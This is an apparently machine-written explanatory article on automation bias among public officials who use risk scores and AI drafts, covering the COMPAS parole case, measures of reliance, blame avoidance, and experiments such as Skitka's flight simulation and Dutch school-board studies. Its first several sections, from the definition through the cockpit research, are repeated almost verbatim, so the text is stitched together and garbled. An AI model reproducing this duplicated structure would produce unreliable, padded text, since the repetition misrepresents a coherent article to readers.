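# Automation bias among hearing officers and caseworkers who use algorithmic advice

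## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than its reliability warrants, so that a person accepts its errors or stops checking for them. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1990s, in research on computerised cockpits. It has since become a concern in public offices, where people who decide on benefits, child protection, detention and parole are often given a risk score, a recommendation or an AI-written draft.

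In July 2016, for example, a panel of the New York state parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, who had been in prison for 26 years, since his arrest at sixteen for his part in a fatal armed robbery. He had no disciplinary infractions in the past decade, but COMPAS, a commercial program that turns a survey about a prisoner into risk scores, gave him a high score for prison misconduct. The panel named that score as a significant concern.

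*Code of Silence*, a 2017 Washington Monthly article by the lawyer Rebecca Wexler, reports that Rodríguez's score rested on a wrong answer. The prison employee who ran the assessment had answered "yes" to a question about whether he appeared to have "notable disciplinary issues". The vendor keeps its formula secret, so Rodríguez compared his results with those of other prisoners. When staff changed the same answer to "no" for another man, that man's score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale. A prison employee then agreed in writing that Rodríguez's answer should change, but nobody changed it. In January 2017 he went before the board with the same high score, and the board released him.

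The account does not support calling the first decision automation bias and the second sound judgement. The 2016 panel cited the score, but it may also have had other reasons for refusing release, and nobody recorded what either panel would have decided without the score.

### The terms

Deference means deciding as the advice suggests, and an override is a decision that departs from it. Deference is a mistake only when the advice is wrong and the person could have known it, as the 2016 panel perhaps could have, because the record showed ten clean years. An override is a mistake when the advice was right.

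Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on automated advice that is wrong, for instance by stopping a benefit because a program matched the claimant to somebody else's wages. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the program did not flag it, for instance by failing to check for a missing pay record that they would once have looked for.

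Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is the rejection of algorithmic advice that is better than one's own judgement. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of military cadets, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give the example of the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the output. They also point out that a person without automation bias need not be averse to algorithms and may simply give the advice the weight it deserves.

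Automation bias is related to selective adherence and anchoring. Selective adherence is following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or an existing belief. Anchoring occurs when the first number a person sees shifts their own estimate toward it, even if they do not adopt the number.

### From cockpits to case files

In the 1990s, pilots increasingly worked with systems that calculated routes and diagnosed faults. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, put pilots through simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. The researchers attributed the errors to pilots' use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

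*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on her work with Mosier, describes one of the clearest early demonstrations of automation bias, in which 80 undergraduates flew a simplified flight simulation with 100 events to respond to. Some had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could fail but the gauges never did. The aid stayed silent on six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid. On another six events, the aid gave instructions that the gauges contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of the six instructions.

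The students with the aid in that experiment still did better overall than those without it, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid was right far more often than it was wrong. An aid can therefore produce automation bias and still improve overall accuracy. The students guessed that the aid gave correct instructions about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed its bad instructions. People's reported trust in a system is thus a poor guide to how much they rely on it.

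Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance on automation "misuse". They called the neglect of automation "disuse", which they linked to false alarms, and they used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who must work with it. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), written for the US Army, also treats under-use and overreliance together, as problems of the same operators. I think abuse deserves more attention in public administration, and in any field where an agency buys the tool and sets the caseload, because the employer may be responsible for some of what looks like an official's bias.

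## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than its reliability warrants, so that a person accepts its errors or stops checking for them. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1990s, in research on computerised cockpits. It has since become a concern in public offices, where the people who decide on benefits, child protection, detention and parole often see a risk score, a recommendation or an AI-written draft.

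In July 2016, for example, a panel of the New York state parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, 26 years after he was arrested, at sixteen, for his part in a fatal armed robbery. He had had no disciplinary infractions in the past decade, but he had a high score for prison misconduct from COMPAS, a commercial program that turns a survey about a prisoner into risk scores. The panel named that score as a significant concern.

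According to the lawyer Rebecca Wexler's *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017), the score was based on a wrong answer. The prison employee who ran the assessment had ticked "yes" when asked whether Rodríguez appeared to have "notable disciplinary issues". The vendor keeps its formula secret, so Rodríguez compared his results with those of other prisoners. When staff changed the same answer to "no" for another man, that man's score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale. A prison employee then agreed in writing that Rodríguez's answer should change, but nobody changed it. In January 2017 he went before the board with the same high score, and the board released him.

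The account is not enough evidence to call the first decision automation bias and the second sound judgement. The 2016 panel cited the score but may have had other reasons, and nobody recorded what either panel would have decided without the score.

### The terms

Deference means following the advice, and an override is a decision that departs from it. Neither is a mistake in itself. Deference is a mistake when the advice is wrong and the person could have known it, as the 2016 panel perhaps could have, given ten clean years. An override is a mistake when the advice is right.

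Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person acts on wrong automated advice, for instance by stopping a benefit because a program matched the claimant to somebody else's wages. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it, for instance when a program overlooks a missing pay record and an official who would once have checked for it does not.

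Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, means rejecting algorithmic advice that is better than one's own judgement. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, a study of military cadets, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give the example of the American warship Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the output. They add that people without automation bias are not necessarily averse to algorithms and may simply use the advice as intended.

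Automation bias is related to selective adherence and anchoring. Selective adherence means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or an existing belief. Anchoring means that a person's own estimate shifts towards a number they saw first.

### From cockpits to case files

In the 1990s, pilots increasingly worked with systems that calculated routes and diagnosed faults. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots through simulated flights that contained opportunities for both omission and commission errors. They defined the bias as the errors that follow when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

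*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on her work with Mosier, describes an early demonstration of automation bias in which 80 undergraduates flew a simplified flight simulation with 100 events to respond to. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could fail but that the gauges never did. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid. On another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the other instruments contradicted, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times.

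The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 without it, because the aid was right far more often than it was wrong. Automation bias can therefore occur even when an aid improves overall accuracy. The students guessed that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%, yet they followed most of its bad instructions. People's reported trust in a system is a poor guide to how much they rely on it.

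Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse", which they blamed largely on false alarms. They used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who work with it. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in the US Army report *A Framework of Automation Use*, likewise started from the finding that operators often under-use automated aids and often rely on them too much. The idea of abuse applies easily to public administration. The agency buys the tool and sets the caseload, so some of what looks like an official's bias may result from the agency's decisions.

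### Who decides, and what the advice looks like

Caseworkers assess, advise or supervise individual clients. They decide, for example, whether a report of neglect calls for a home visit, or how closely to watch someone on release. Adjudicators make an agency's first decision on a claim, such as whether someone who lost a job qualifies for unemployment benefits. Hearing officers, called referees or administrative law judges in some systems, hear disputes over what an agency has done. They take testimony, judge whom to believe and issue a decision. Parole commissioners and judges who set bail are neither caseworkers nor hearing officers in this sense, but they use similar algorithmic scores and more researchers have studied them.

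Algorithmic advice can be a score, a recommendation or a drafted text, and the form affects how easily deference can be measured. A score, such as an 8 out of 10 for misconduct, does not tell the official what to do, so an observer can count agreement only after somebody has set a cut-off above which the score means "deny". A recommendation ("eligible", "release") can be compared directly with the official's decision. Deference to a drafted text is the hardest to measure. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, note that a language model's output can be partly correct. A hearing officer might keep a draft's accurate summary of the law along with its mistaken reading of a witness. The officer might also sign a draft that leaves out the claimant's best argument, an error of omission that comparing the draft with the signed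 decision would not reveal.

ProPublica has reported on a Louisiana law that gives much of the parole board's power to a risk score. To the extent that the law makes the score binding, officials cannot choose whether to follow it, so a wrong result is a fault of the rule or the score, not automation bias.

### Why agreement does not show bias

Records from working offices usually contain the advice and the final decision, so the easiest measure to compute is how often the two match. A high match rate can occur without rubber-stamping. If an official and a tool each decide 90% of yes-or-no cases correctly, and their mistakes are independent, they would agree in 82% of cases even if the official never saw the advice.

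Officials who follow a tool equally often can also differ widely in accuracy. Suppose two officials each follow a tool in 95 of 100 cases, and the tool is right in 90. The first follows all 90 correct recommendations and rejects five of the ten wrong ones, and so decides 95 cases correctly. The second follows all ten wrong recommendations and rejects five correct ones, and so decides only 85 correctly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, makes the general point that agreement with an AI system does not show whether the person was right or how the advice changed the person's mind.

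Override rates have the same weakness, and they also depend on local rules. According to San Quentin News, a 2016 New York law requires the parole board to explain in writing any denial that departs from the COMPAS score, which makes one kind of override more work. Vera Institute of Justice's *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* examined 168 transcripts of the board's hearings that ended in denial, and in 85% of them the person had a low risk score for violence and arrest. The sample was not representative and contained only denials, so it gives no override rate for the board as a whole. But it shows that officials who have a score can still depart from it often, perhaps because they care about things the score does not measure, such as the gravity of the crime.

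### The measures

A person whose answer matches the advice may have reached it independently, so many experiments ask for an answer, show the advice and ask again. Kahn and colleagues did this with a target-identification task. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes four possible outcomes when the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right. A person who was wrong can switch to the correct advice or reject it. A person who was right can keep their answer or switch to the wrong advice, which is over-reliance.

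Suppose an adjudicator decides 200 yes-or-no claims alone and gets 160 right, and a tool gets 170 of the same claims right. They agree on 150 claims and are both right on 140 of them. On the other 50, the tool is right on 30 and the adjudicator on 20. After seeing the advice, the adjudicator switches to the tool's answer on 24 of the 30 where the tool is right and 12 of the 20 where it is wrong, and changes no other answers. The formulas below for agreement, switching and reliance follow *Knowing About Knowing* (2023).

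| Measure | Calculation | Adjudicator's result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final decisions that match the advice ÷ all decisions | 186/200 = 93% |
| Override rate | Final decisions that depart from the advice ÷ all decisions | 14/200 = 7% |
| Switching rate | Switches to the advice ÷ initial disagreements | 36/50 = 72% |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to correct advice ÷ initial disagreements where the advice was right | 24/30 = 80% |
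| Relative self-reliance | Refusals of wrong advice ÷ initial disagreements where the person was right | 8/20 = 40% |
| Accuracy when the advice is right | Correct final decisions ÷ cases with correct advice | 164/170 = 96% |
| Accuracy when the advice is wrong | Correct final decisions ÷ cases with wrong advice | 8/30 = 27% |

The adjudicator decided 80% of cases correctly without the advice (unaided accuracy) and 86% with it (assisted accuracy). The tool alone was correct in 85%, so the pair achieved complementarity, which means that together they outperformed the better of the two alone. But on the 30 claims where the tool was wrong, the adjudicator's accuracy fell from 67% without the advice to 27% with it. An agency that looked only at overall accuracy would miss this drop.

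The last row of the table is informative because it includes a comparison with unaided accuracy. Tools may go wrong on hard cases that people would also get wrong on their own, and then a low figure is not a sign of bias. Skitka's experiment avoided this problem because students without the aid hardly ever missed the six critical events. Comparing a group that sees the advice with one that does not also avoids asking for a first answer, which officials seldom have to give in their normal work before they see the score.

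Reliance on advice is harder to measure when the answer is an amount of money than when it is yes or no. If the correct weekly benefit is $300, a caseworker who first estimated $100 and then adopts the tool's $250 has followed wrong advice but come closer to the correct amount. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) counts such a move to a less wrong answer as good reliance in numerical tasks, but treats all wrong answers as equally wrong in multiple-choice questions from a law-school admission test. Raees and Papangelis found that definitions and measures are fragmented across the field, and that 20 of the 22 studies that met their criteria used novices, so typical figures may not apply to experienced officials.

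### How researchers decide what was correct

Most of these measures depend on knowing the right answer. Where the rules are definite, as with many questions of benefit eligibility, researchers can write test cases and have experts verify the answers beforehand. This gives the clearest standard for comparison, but the cases are less realistic, and the method works less well for questions such as whether a child is safe at home. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that overreliance is harder to detect when there is no clear benchmark for a correct answer.

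Blind quality review works better for real files. A second official decides the case again without seeing the first decision or the advice. The blinding is essential because a reviewer who has seen the same advice may make the same mistake. Reviewers who read only the paper file miss whatever a hearing officer learned from the witnesses. Two competent reviewers can also differ, so disagreement with one reviewer does not prove the first decision was wrong.

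Reversals on appeal are easy to count but are an unreliable measure of error. They omit people who wrongly lose and do not appeal, and appeal bodies reverse decisions for faulty procedure as well as for wrong results. New York State Board of Parole's *Administrative Appeal Decision* (2021) records the reversal of a 2020 parole denial after an appeal arguing that the board had not considered COMPAS or had departed from it. The record does not establish whether the person was safe to release. A study that counted this reversal as evidence of an error would be treating departure from the algorithm as a mistake by definition, and agreement with it as accuracy.

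The remaining measure is what happened afterwards, such as a new arrest or a missed court date. An arrest reflects what the police did as well as what the person did. Half of the evidence is also often missing, which is a larger problem.

### The missing outcome

When a board refuses to release someone, nobody sees what that person would have done outside, whereas anyone can later check whether police rearrested a person it released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision under study determines which outcomes can be observed. An official who follows a wrongly high score and keeps someone locked up will therefore rarely see evidence of the mistake.

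Using the arrest rate among released prisoners to estimate the rate among those denied release is risky, because the board chose whom to release. Suppose a tool rates 300 prisoners as high risk, the board releases 60 of them, and police arrest 15 of the 60, or 25%. If the same rate held for the other 240, 180 of them would have stayed free of arrest. But commissioners may have picked the 60 for good reasons that no database contains, such as a convincing interview. If the true rate among the 240 was 50%, only 120 would have stayed free of arrest, and the records are consistent with either figure.

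*An algorithmic assessment of parole decisions* addresses this difficulty in New York. It predicts arrests within three years for people who left prison on parole between 2012 and 2015. One of its checks tests the predictions on people who were denied parole and later released when their sentences expired. This recovers some of the missing outcomes, though these people were older by then and left prison under different conditions. It recovers none for prisoners with a maximum sentence of life, because their sentences never expire.

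## Why people follow or reject advice, and when following it lowers accuracy

Two officials can sign the same wrong recommendation for different reasons. One may not have had time to open the file, while the other may have read it and disagreed but worried about having to defend departing from the tool. More time per case would help the first official but do little for the second. Researchers have proposed several explanations for deference, and each predicts that it will rise and fall under different conditions.

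### Effort, anchoring and trust

People may accept wrong advice to avoid the work of checking it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats reliance as a choice between engaging with the task, by doing it alone or verifying the advice, and accepting the advice with almost no effort. On this account, people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from a right answer, so they should accept wrong advice more often when checking is laborious and less often when a right answer is worth more to them.

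Five experiments tested this with 731 participants, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people who saw an explanation with the AI's answer accepted its errors as often as people who saw only the answer. In harder mazes, the explanation reduced over-reliance because checking the explanation took much less work than solving the maze alone. Over-reliance also fell when the explanations were easier to follow and when a correct answer paid more.

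An adjudicator in a benefits office can compare a tool's wage figure with a payslip in a minute, but may have to telephone an employer to learn why someone left a job. The effort account predicts that adjudicators will defer more on the reason for leaving than on the wage, and more when caseloads grow. Earlier research is consistent with these predictions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova), a study of a child-abuse hotline, reviews work that links complex tasks and time pressure to more over-reliance, and social accountability to less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists the preference for mental shortcuts as a strong predictor of automation bias.

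The anchoring explanation predicts errors even from people who check the advice. An official who reads the whole file after seeing a score of 8 may still end up with a higher estimate than the file alone would have suggested. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants anchored on a displayed score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in them. If anchoring is the cause, officials who write down an estimate before they see the score should be influenced less by it. People in the maze experiments responded to pay and to easier checks, which counts against the idea that anchoring makes over-reliance inevitable. Those results do not rule out anchoring as a contributing cause.

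People can also trust a tool more or less than its reliability justifies. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), AI assistance raised workers' accuracy by 21 percentage points, yet they gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight that the laws of probability would justify. In the paper's simulation, better-calibrated trust added about 2.6 points with a strong AI and almost nothing with a weak one. Because these workers trusted the AI too little, warning them against over-reliance could have lowered their accuracy.

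People can also misjudge how much of the advice is new to them. In an invented example, one family in five with a certain kind of complaint needs an investigation, and an earlier report of neglect triples the odds. A caseworker who knows about the earlier report should put the chance at 43%. If the risk score is high only because of that report, it adds no information. A caseworker who treats the score as fresh evidence triples the odds again and arrives at 69%. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, build their model around this error, which economists call correlation neglect. It should lower accuracy most when the official and the tool use the same file.

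### Blame, rank and the cost of disagreeing

An official may recognise that the advice is wrong and follow it anyway, because agreeing is safer. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) considers two ways a recommendation could affect judges who set bail. If it matters only as information, it should change nothing for judges who already know the risk level behind it. But it may also give them what Albright calls "reputational cover", because a judge who releases someone on the tool's recommendation can share the blame for a later crime with whoever set the recommendation. In that case, releases should become more common. Judges in Kentucky did become more lenient when the state added recommendations to existing risk levels.

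Albright models judges as risking only their reputations when they decide whether to detain a defendant. The risk falls mostly on release, because a crime by a released defendant looks like the judge's mistake, whereas nobody can show that a detained defendant would have stayed out of trouble. A recommendation to release reduces the damage to the judge's reputation if the defendant commits a crime, while a recommendation to detain can increase it. In Milwaukee, a district attorney faced calls for removal after a person on low bail committed a lethal crime, and critics objected in part that the bail had not matched the risk assessment.

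If officials follow advice to avoid blame, they should follow it more often when the public is watching. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and rates of pretrial misconduct barely changed. Effort and trust explain this less well, since an approaching election presumably did not make the tool more reliable or harder to check. A prediction without a recommendation may work differently. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, argue from a Swiss experiment that such a prediction can leave officials more open to blame, because supervisors can compare it with the result.

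McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model the cost of departing from a recommendation. The extra cost might come from an audit or a public backlash, or from the way people feel losses more sharply when they have left a default. Their judge releases a defendant if the chance of a new offence or a missed court date is no higher than a threshold:

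Threshold = cost of wrongly detaining ÷ (cost of wrongly detaining + cost of wrongly releasing + extra cost of wrongly releasing against advice)

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a judge assigns a loss of 1 to wrongly detaining someone and a loss of 3 to wrongly releasing someone. The judge will release anyone whose risk is 25% or less. If the tool recommends detention and a mistake against its advice adds a further loss of 4, the threshold drops to 12.5%. A judge who puts the risk at 20% after considering everything, including the recommendation, will now detain a defendant they would otherwise have released at the same estimate.

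In this model, a higher extra cost produces more agreement with the tool and worse decisions, because the judge's own information no longer affects the outcome as it should. The distortion is greatest in uncertain cases and disappears when the judge is sure of the answer. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings any recommendation is worse than none, and show that a tool can improve decisions by withholding recommendations where it is least certain. Explaining the tool's error rate to such a judge would not help much, because the judge already understands it.

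Overriding advice is probably riskier for people with less independence. A caseworker on probation has more to fear from a manager than a hearing officer with a protected post does. At the hotline that Fogliato and colleagues studied, workers needed a supervisor's approval to close the highest-scoring calls without an investigation, and the researchers saw a slight tendency towards automation bias in those cases. The workers' lower rank may explain this, but so may the extra work of asking for approval.

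Independence also makes it easier to ignore good advice. According to a research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, judges differ widely in how closely they follow risk scores, and they follow them inconsistently for different types of defendant.

### Selective adherence and aversion

Under selective adherence, deference to equally reliable advice varies with who the client is. Fogliato and colleagues cite a finding by Albright that judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. That pattern fits selective adherence, but differences between the cases could also explain it.

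Bushway and colleagues studied sentencing in Maryland, where human errors had produced some wrong recommendations. Judges became more lenient when the recommended sentence for a violent offence was too low by mistake, but they tended to discount recommendations that were too high, so they seem not to have given all advice the same weight. They may have preferred leniency, or they may have looked harder for mistakes that would keep a person in prison longer.

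People often rely less on an algorithmic tool after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake, according to research that Fogliato and colleagues review. Giving them some control over the tool can counter this algorithm aversion.

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model a judge who disagrees with a recommendation and must decide whether to follow it. The judge is less likely to follow it when a larger share of past predictions proved wrong. In a variant of the model, the judge is less likely to follow it when the tool labels more people high-risk, because the judge can act on only so many warnings. In another, the judge is more likely to follow it when the tool is shown in a larger share of cases. If so, a trial that shows a score in half of a judge's cases could understate the effect of showing it in every case. The paper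 illustrates these ideas with simulations, so they remain hypotheses about how judges behave.

The selective labels problem could make aversion one-sided, because a parole board will probably hear about a crime by someone the tool rated low-risk but will seldom learn that a high rating was wrong. The board would therefore likely come to distrust advice to release faster than advice to detain, whatever the tool's real error rates.

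Decision records seldom show which of these causes applies. Asking officials for a private estimate as well as a decision would help, because anchoring or misplaced trust moves the estimate itself towards the advice, while fear of blame can change the decision without changing the estimate.

### When following advice lowers accuracy

Whatever causes deference, its effect on accuracy depends on how often the advice is right and on how people respond to right and wrong advice. Let q be the share of cases in which the advice is right. Let G be the improvement in people's accuracy on those cases, and let L be the fall in their accuracy on the rest. Then:

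Gain in accuracy = q × G − (1 − q) × L

The figures in this table are invented.

| Cases | Number | Correct without advice | Correct with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 85 | 80% (68 cases) | 90% (76.5 cases) |
| Advice is wrong | 15 | 60% (9 cases) | 25% (3.75 cases) |
| All | 100 | 77% | 80.25% |

Here G is 10 points and L is 35 points. The net gain is 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 35, or 3.25 points, so accuracy rises from 77% to about 80%. The algorithm alone would have been right in 85% of cases.

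The advice breaks even when q × G equals (1 − q) × L, which gives:

Break-even q = L ÷ (G + L)

With these figures the break-even point is 35 ÷ 45, or about 78%. Each wrong recommendation lowers accuracy 3.5 times as much as a right one raises it, so the tool has to be right at least 3.5 times for every time it is wrong. If q falls to 75%, people are 75% accurate without the tool and 73.75% accurate with it, so the tool lowers their accuracy even though it is as accurate as they are.

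An agency could cross this line without noticing. Suppose it adopts a tool after tests show that it is right 85% of the time. The benefit rules then change, and the tool's accuracy drops to 75%. If staff trust it as much as before, a tool that used to help them now makes their decisions less accurate. The average also doesn't show who gains and who loses. In the example, 8.5 more people get a correct decision where the advice is right, and 5.25 fewer do where it is wrong. If the tool is wrong mainly about one kind of claimant, such as people with irregular work, that group bears nearly all of the loss.

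G and L depend on how readily people defer. Both are zero for someone who ignores the tool. For someone who always follows it, G is 20 points, L is 60, and accuracy is the tool's own 85%. In this example, always following the tool is more accurate than the mixture of deference and judgement that gave 80%, so an agency that cared only about average accuracy would have no reason to keep a person who checked the advice this badly.

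Experimental data give a milder picture. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, detecting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The AI was right in 77% of cases. Their estimates imply that advice raised accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points where it was right and lowered it by about 5.3 where it was wrong, for a net gain of about 3 points. At those rates, advice would lower overall accuracy if the AI were right less than about 49% of the time.

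The loss was small partly because people rarely changed their minds. When the AI correctly contradicted their first answer, they adopted its answer 34% of the time. When it wrongly contradicted a correct first answer, they kept their own 80% of the time. Officials who see the advice before they have formed a view may be easier to sway.

### What complementarity requires

People who use a tool that is more accurate than they are will outperform it only if they correct more of its errors than they create by rejecting its good advice. In the invented example, people correct 3.75 of the tool's 15 errors and wrongly reject 8.5 of its 85 correct recommendations, so their accuracy is 4.75 points lower than the tool's. If they rejected only 5% of the correct recommendations, they would need to correct a little over 28% of the wrong ones to outperform the tool. If they accepted all the correct recommendations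 and decided the remaining cases with their unaided accuracy of 60%, they would reach 94%.

Getting near that ceiling usually takes information that the model lacks. For example, a hearing officer may hear a witness explain a gap in employment that appears in the database only as a blank. It also helps if the tool and the person make mistakes on different cases. *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (2022) compared decision aids whose errors resembled people's with aids whose errors did not. It found that people gained slightly more from the dissimilar aids, because those aids were more often right where people were wrong. But people using them also fell further short of the best result the pair could have reached.

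Officials also need some ability to tell when the tool is wrong, because extra information is of little use if they override the tool in the wrong cases. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) found that 90% of the bail judges in its sample did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random ones.

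Confidence is a poor substitute for this ability, even when it is well founded. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider people and algorithms whose probabilities are calibrated, meaning that of all the cases to which one of them gives a 70% chance of being positive, 70% turn out positive. They prove that a fixed rule for combining such probabilities into yes-or-no decisions can guarantee at least the accuracy of the weaker partner only if it essentially always follows the same partner. Neither averaging the two probabilities nor siding with whoever is more confident offers that guarantee.

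Suppose an adjudicator gives each of 100 claims an 80% chance of being valid, and 80 of them are. For 25 of the claims, a tool puts the chance at 40%. Perhaps only 5 of those 25 are valid, along with all of the other 75. The adjudicator's 80% is then correct on average but far too high for the claims on which the tool disagrees. Siding with the more confident of the two would mean following the adjudicator and accepting all 25, 20 of them wrongly. In another office, the tool could be the one that is wrong when they disagree, even if the stated probabilities were the same.

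The theorem concerns guarantees, so some pairs may still do well. Peng and colleagues identify ways around it. Combining the two judgements can help if they are independent, but they seldom are when the tool and the official use the same file. An agency can also record both judgements alongside the true outcomes and learn which to trust for each kind of case.

The remaining exception is that either the official or the algorithm can safely decide by default if the other overrides only errors that are beyond doubt, such as a score that staff calculated from another person's record. Most officials have much broader discretion than this.

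Amin and colleagues combine these requirements in one account, in which the benefit of advice equals the value of the information it adds to what the person already knows, minus a penalty for using the advice badly. Both the value and the penalty depend on overlap, the share of the tool's information that the person already has.

In one model, people who double-count evidence they share with the tool still gain from its advice when that overlap is low. At intermediate overlap, advice makes their decisions worse unless the tool is accurate enough. At high overlap, the best choice is always either the person alone or the tool alone. If tools keep improving and people do not learn to use them better, the tool alone eventually becomes the best choice in the model at every level of overlap. The model covers only the quality of decisions, not other reasons for having a person decide, such as a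 claimant's interest in being heard.

### Predicting risk and choosing whom to help

A tool can predict perfectly and still recommend the wrong action. For example, an employment office might have one training place and three jobseekers, with these invented chances of finding work.

| Jobseeker | Chance without the course | Chance with the course | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
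| B | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| C | 80% | 82% | 2 points |

Suppose A is more likely than B to stay unemployed, but a course that has room for only one of them would help B four times as much. A tool that ranks people by their risk of staying unemployed will correctly put A first. A caseworker who gives B the place has overridden an accurate prediction but may have made the better decision, depending on whether the office aims to help those in greatest need or to get the most people into work.

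Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, studies this conflict at the Swedish Public Employment Service, whose algorithm recommends support for jobseekers with the highest predicted risk of long-term unemployment. Ranking by risk also produces the most employment only if people with worse chances of finding work on their own always gain more from support. Detention is simpler, because detaining the people most likely to offend prevents the most crime. Job programmes may not help the highest-risk jobseekers most, so caseworkers may be able to improve on the algorithm.

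Swedish caseworkers reduced employment overall when they departed from the algorithm's advice. Jobseekers book a time slot and the service allocates caseworkers to the slots more or less at random, so Rambjer could compare caseworkers who departed from the algorithm to different degrees. Among people whom caseworkers left to search for work on their own, the employment rate was 1.3 percentage points lower than Rambjer estimates it would have been under the algorithm. This suggests that caseworkers had withheld support from some people who needed it more. Only 20% of caseworkers beat the algorithm on this measure.

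Poor prediction does not seem to explain the whole result. When caseworkers recorded good job prospects as their reason for departing from a recommendation, the people they chose found work more often than a random selection would have. Rambjer concludes that caseworkers were probably pursuing other aims as well. The algorithm had recommended a disproportionate amount of support for immigrants, and the caseworkers' choices moved support towards native Swedes. Employment among natives fell, and employment among immigrants did not change.

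An agency could instead train a model to predict how much each person would benefit. This is harder than predicting risk, because nobody observes the same person both with and without the programme. Rambjer notes that it takes randomized experiments or very detailed records, both of which are difficult to obtain when caseworkers choose who gets support.

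## Experiments with simulated decisions

In simulated cases, researchers can write the file, decide whether the advice will be right, and randomly assign people to different versions, which they cannot do when they study the records of a working office. Some experiments compare how people respond to an algorithm's advice and to the same advice from a human expert. Others compare people who receive advice with people who do not, or measure how far decisions fall from the correct answer. The same behaviour can count as automation bias in one of these comparisons and not in another.

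### Algorithmic advice against human advice

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants played members of a school board that had hired three teachers for a trial year and could keep only two. Dutch school boards include volunteers such as parents, so a lay person could face such a choice. The scenario is based on the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job over an algorithmic score despite a good record.

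Participants saw a table that gave, for each teacher, a short written evaluation from the personnel office and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted how well the teacher would perform. Some participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the score, and others read that consultants had. Both groups read that the score was 95% accurate.

The three teachers had scores of 4, 6 and 8, but the one with the 4 always had a good or mixed written evaluation, and one of the others had the worst. A participant who dropped the teacher with the 4 had therefore followed the score against the written evidence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc predicted that more participants would do this when they believed the score came from an algorithm.

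| Experiment | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Among citizens, the source of the score made no detectable difference. With both samples combined, 11.1% followed the algorithm and 10.5% followed the experts. The margin of error matters because so few people followed either. If 10.5% of people follow an expert, the combined data are compatible with about 8% to about 15% following an algorithm. That rules out a large preference for algorithms but not a modest one.

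The civil servants followed the algorithm less often than they followed the experts, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. These participants answered a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had used a discriminatory algorithm to select families for fraud checks. When the researchers asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm, a third of the sample named that case.

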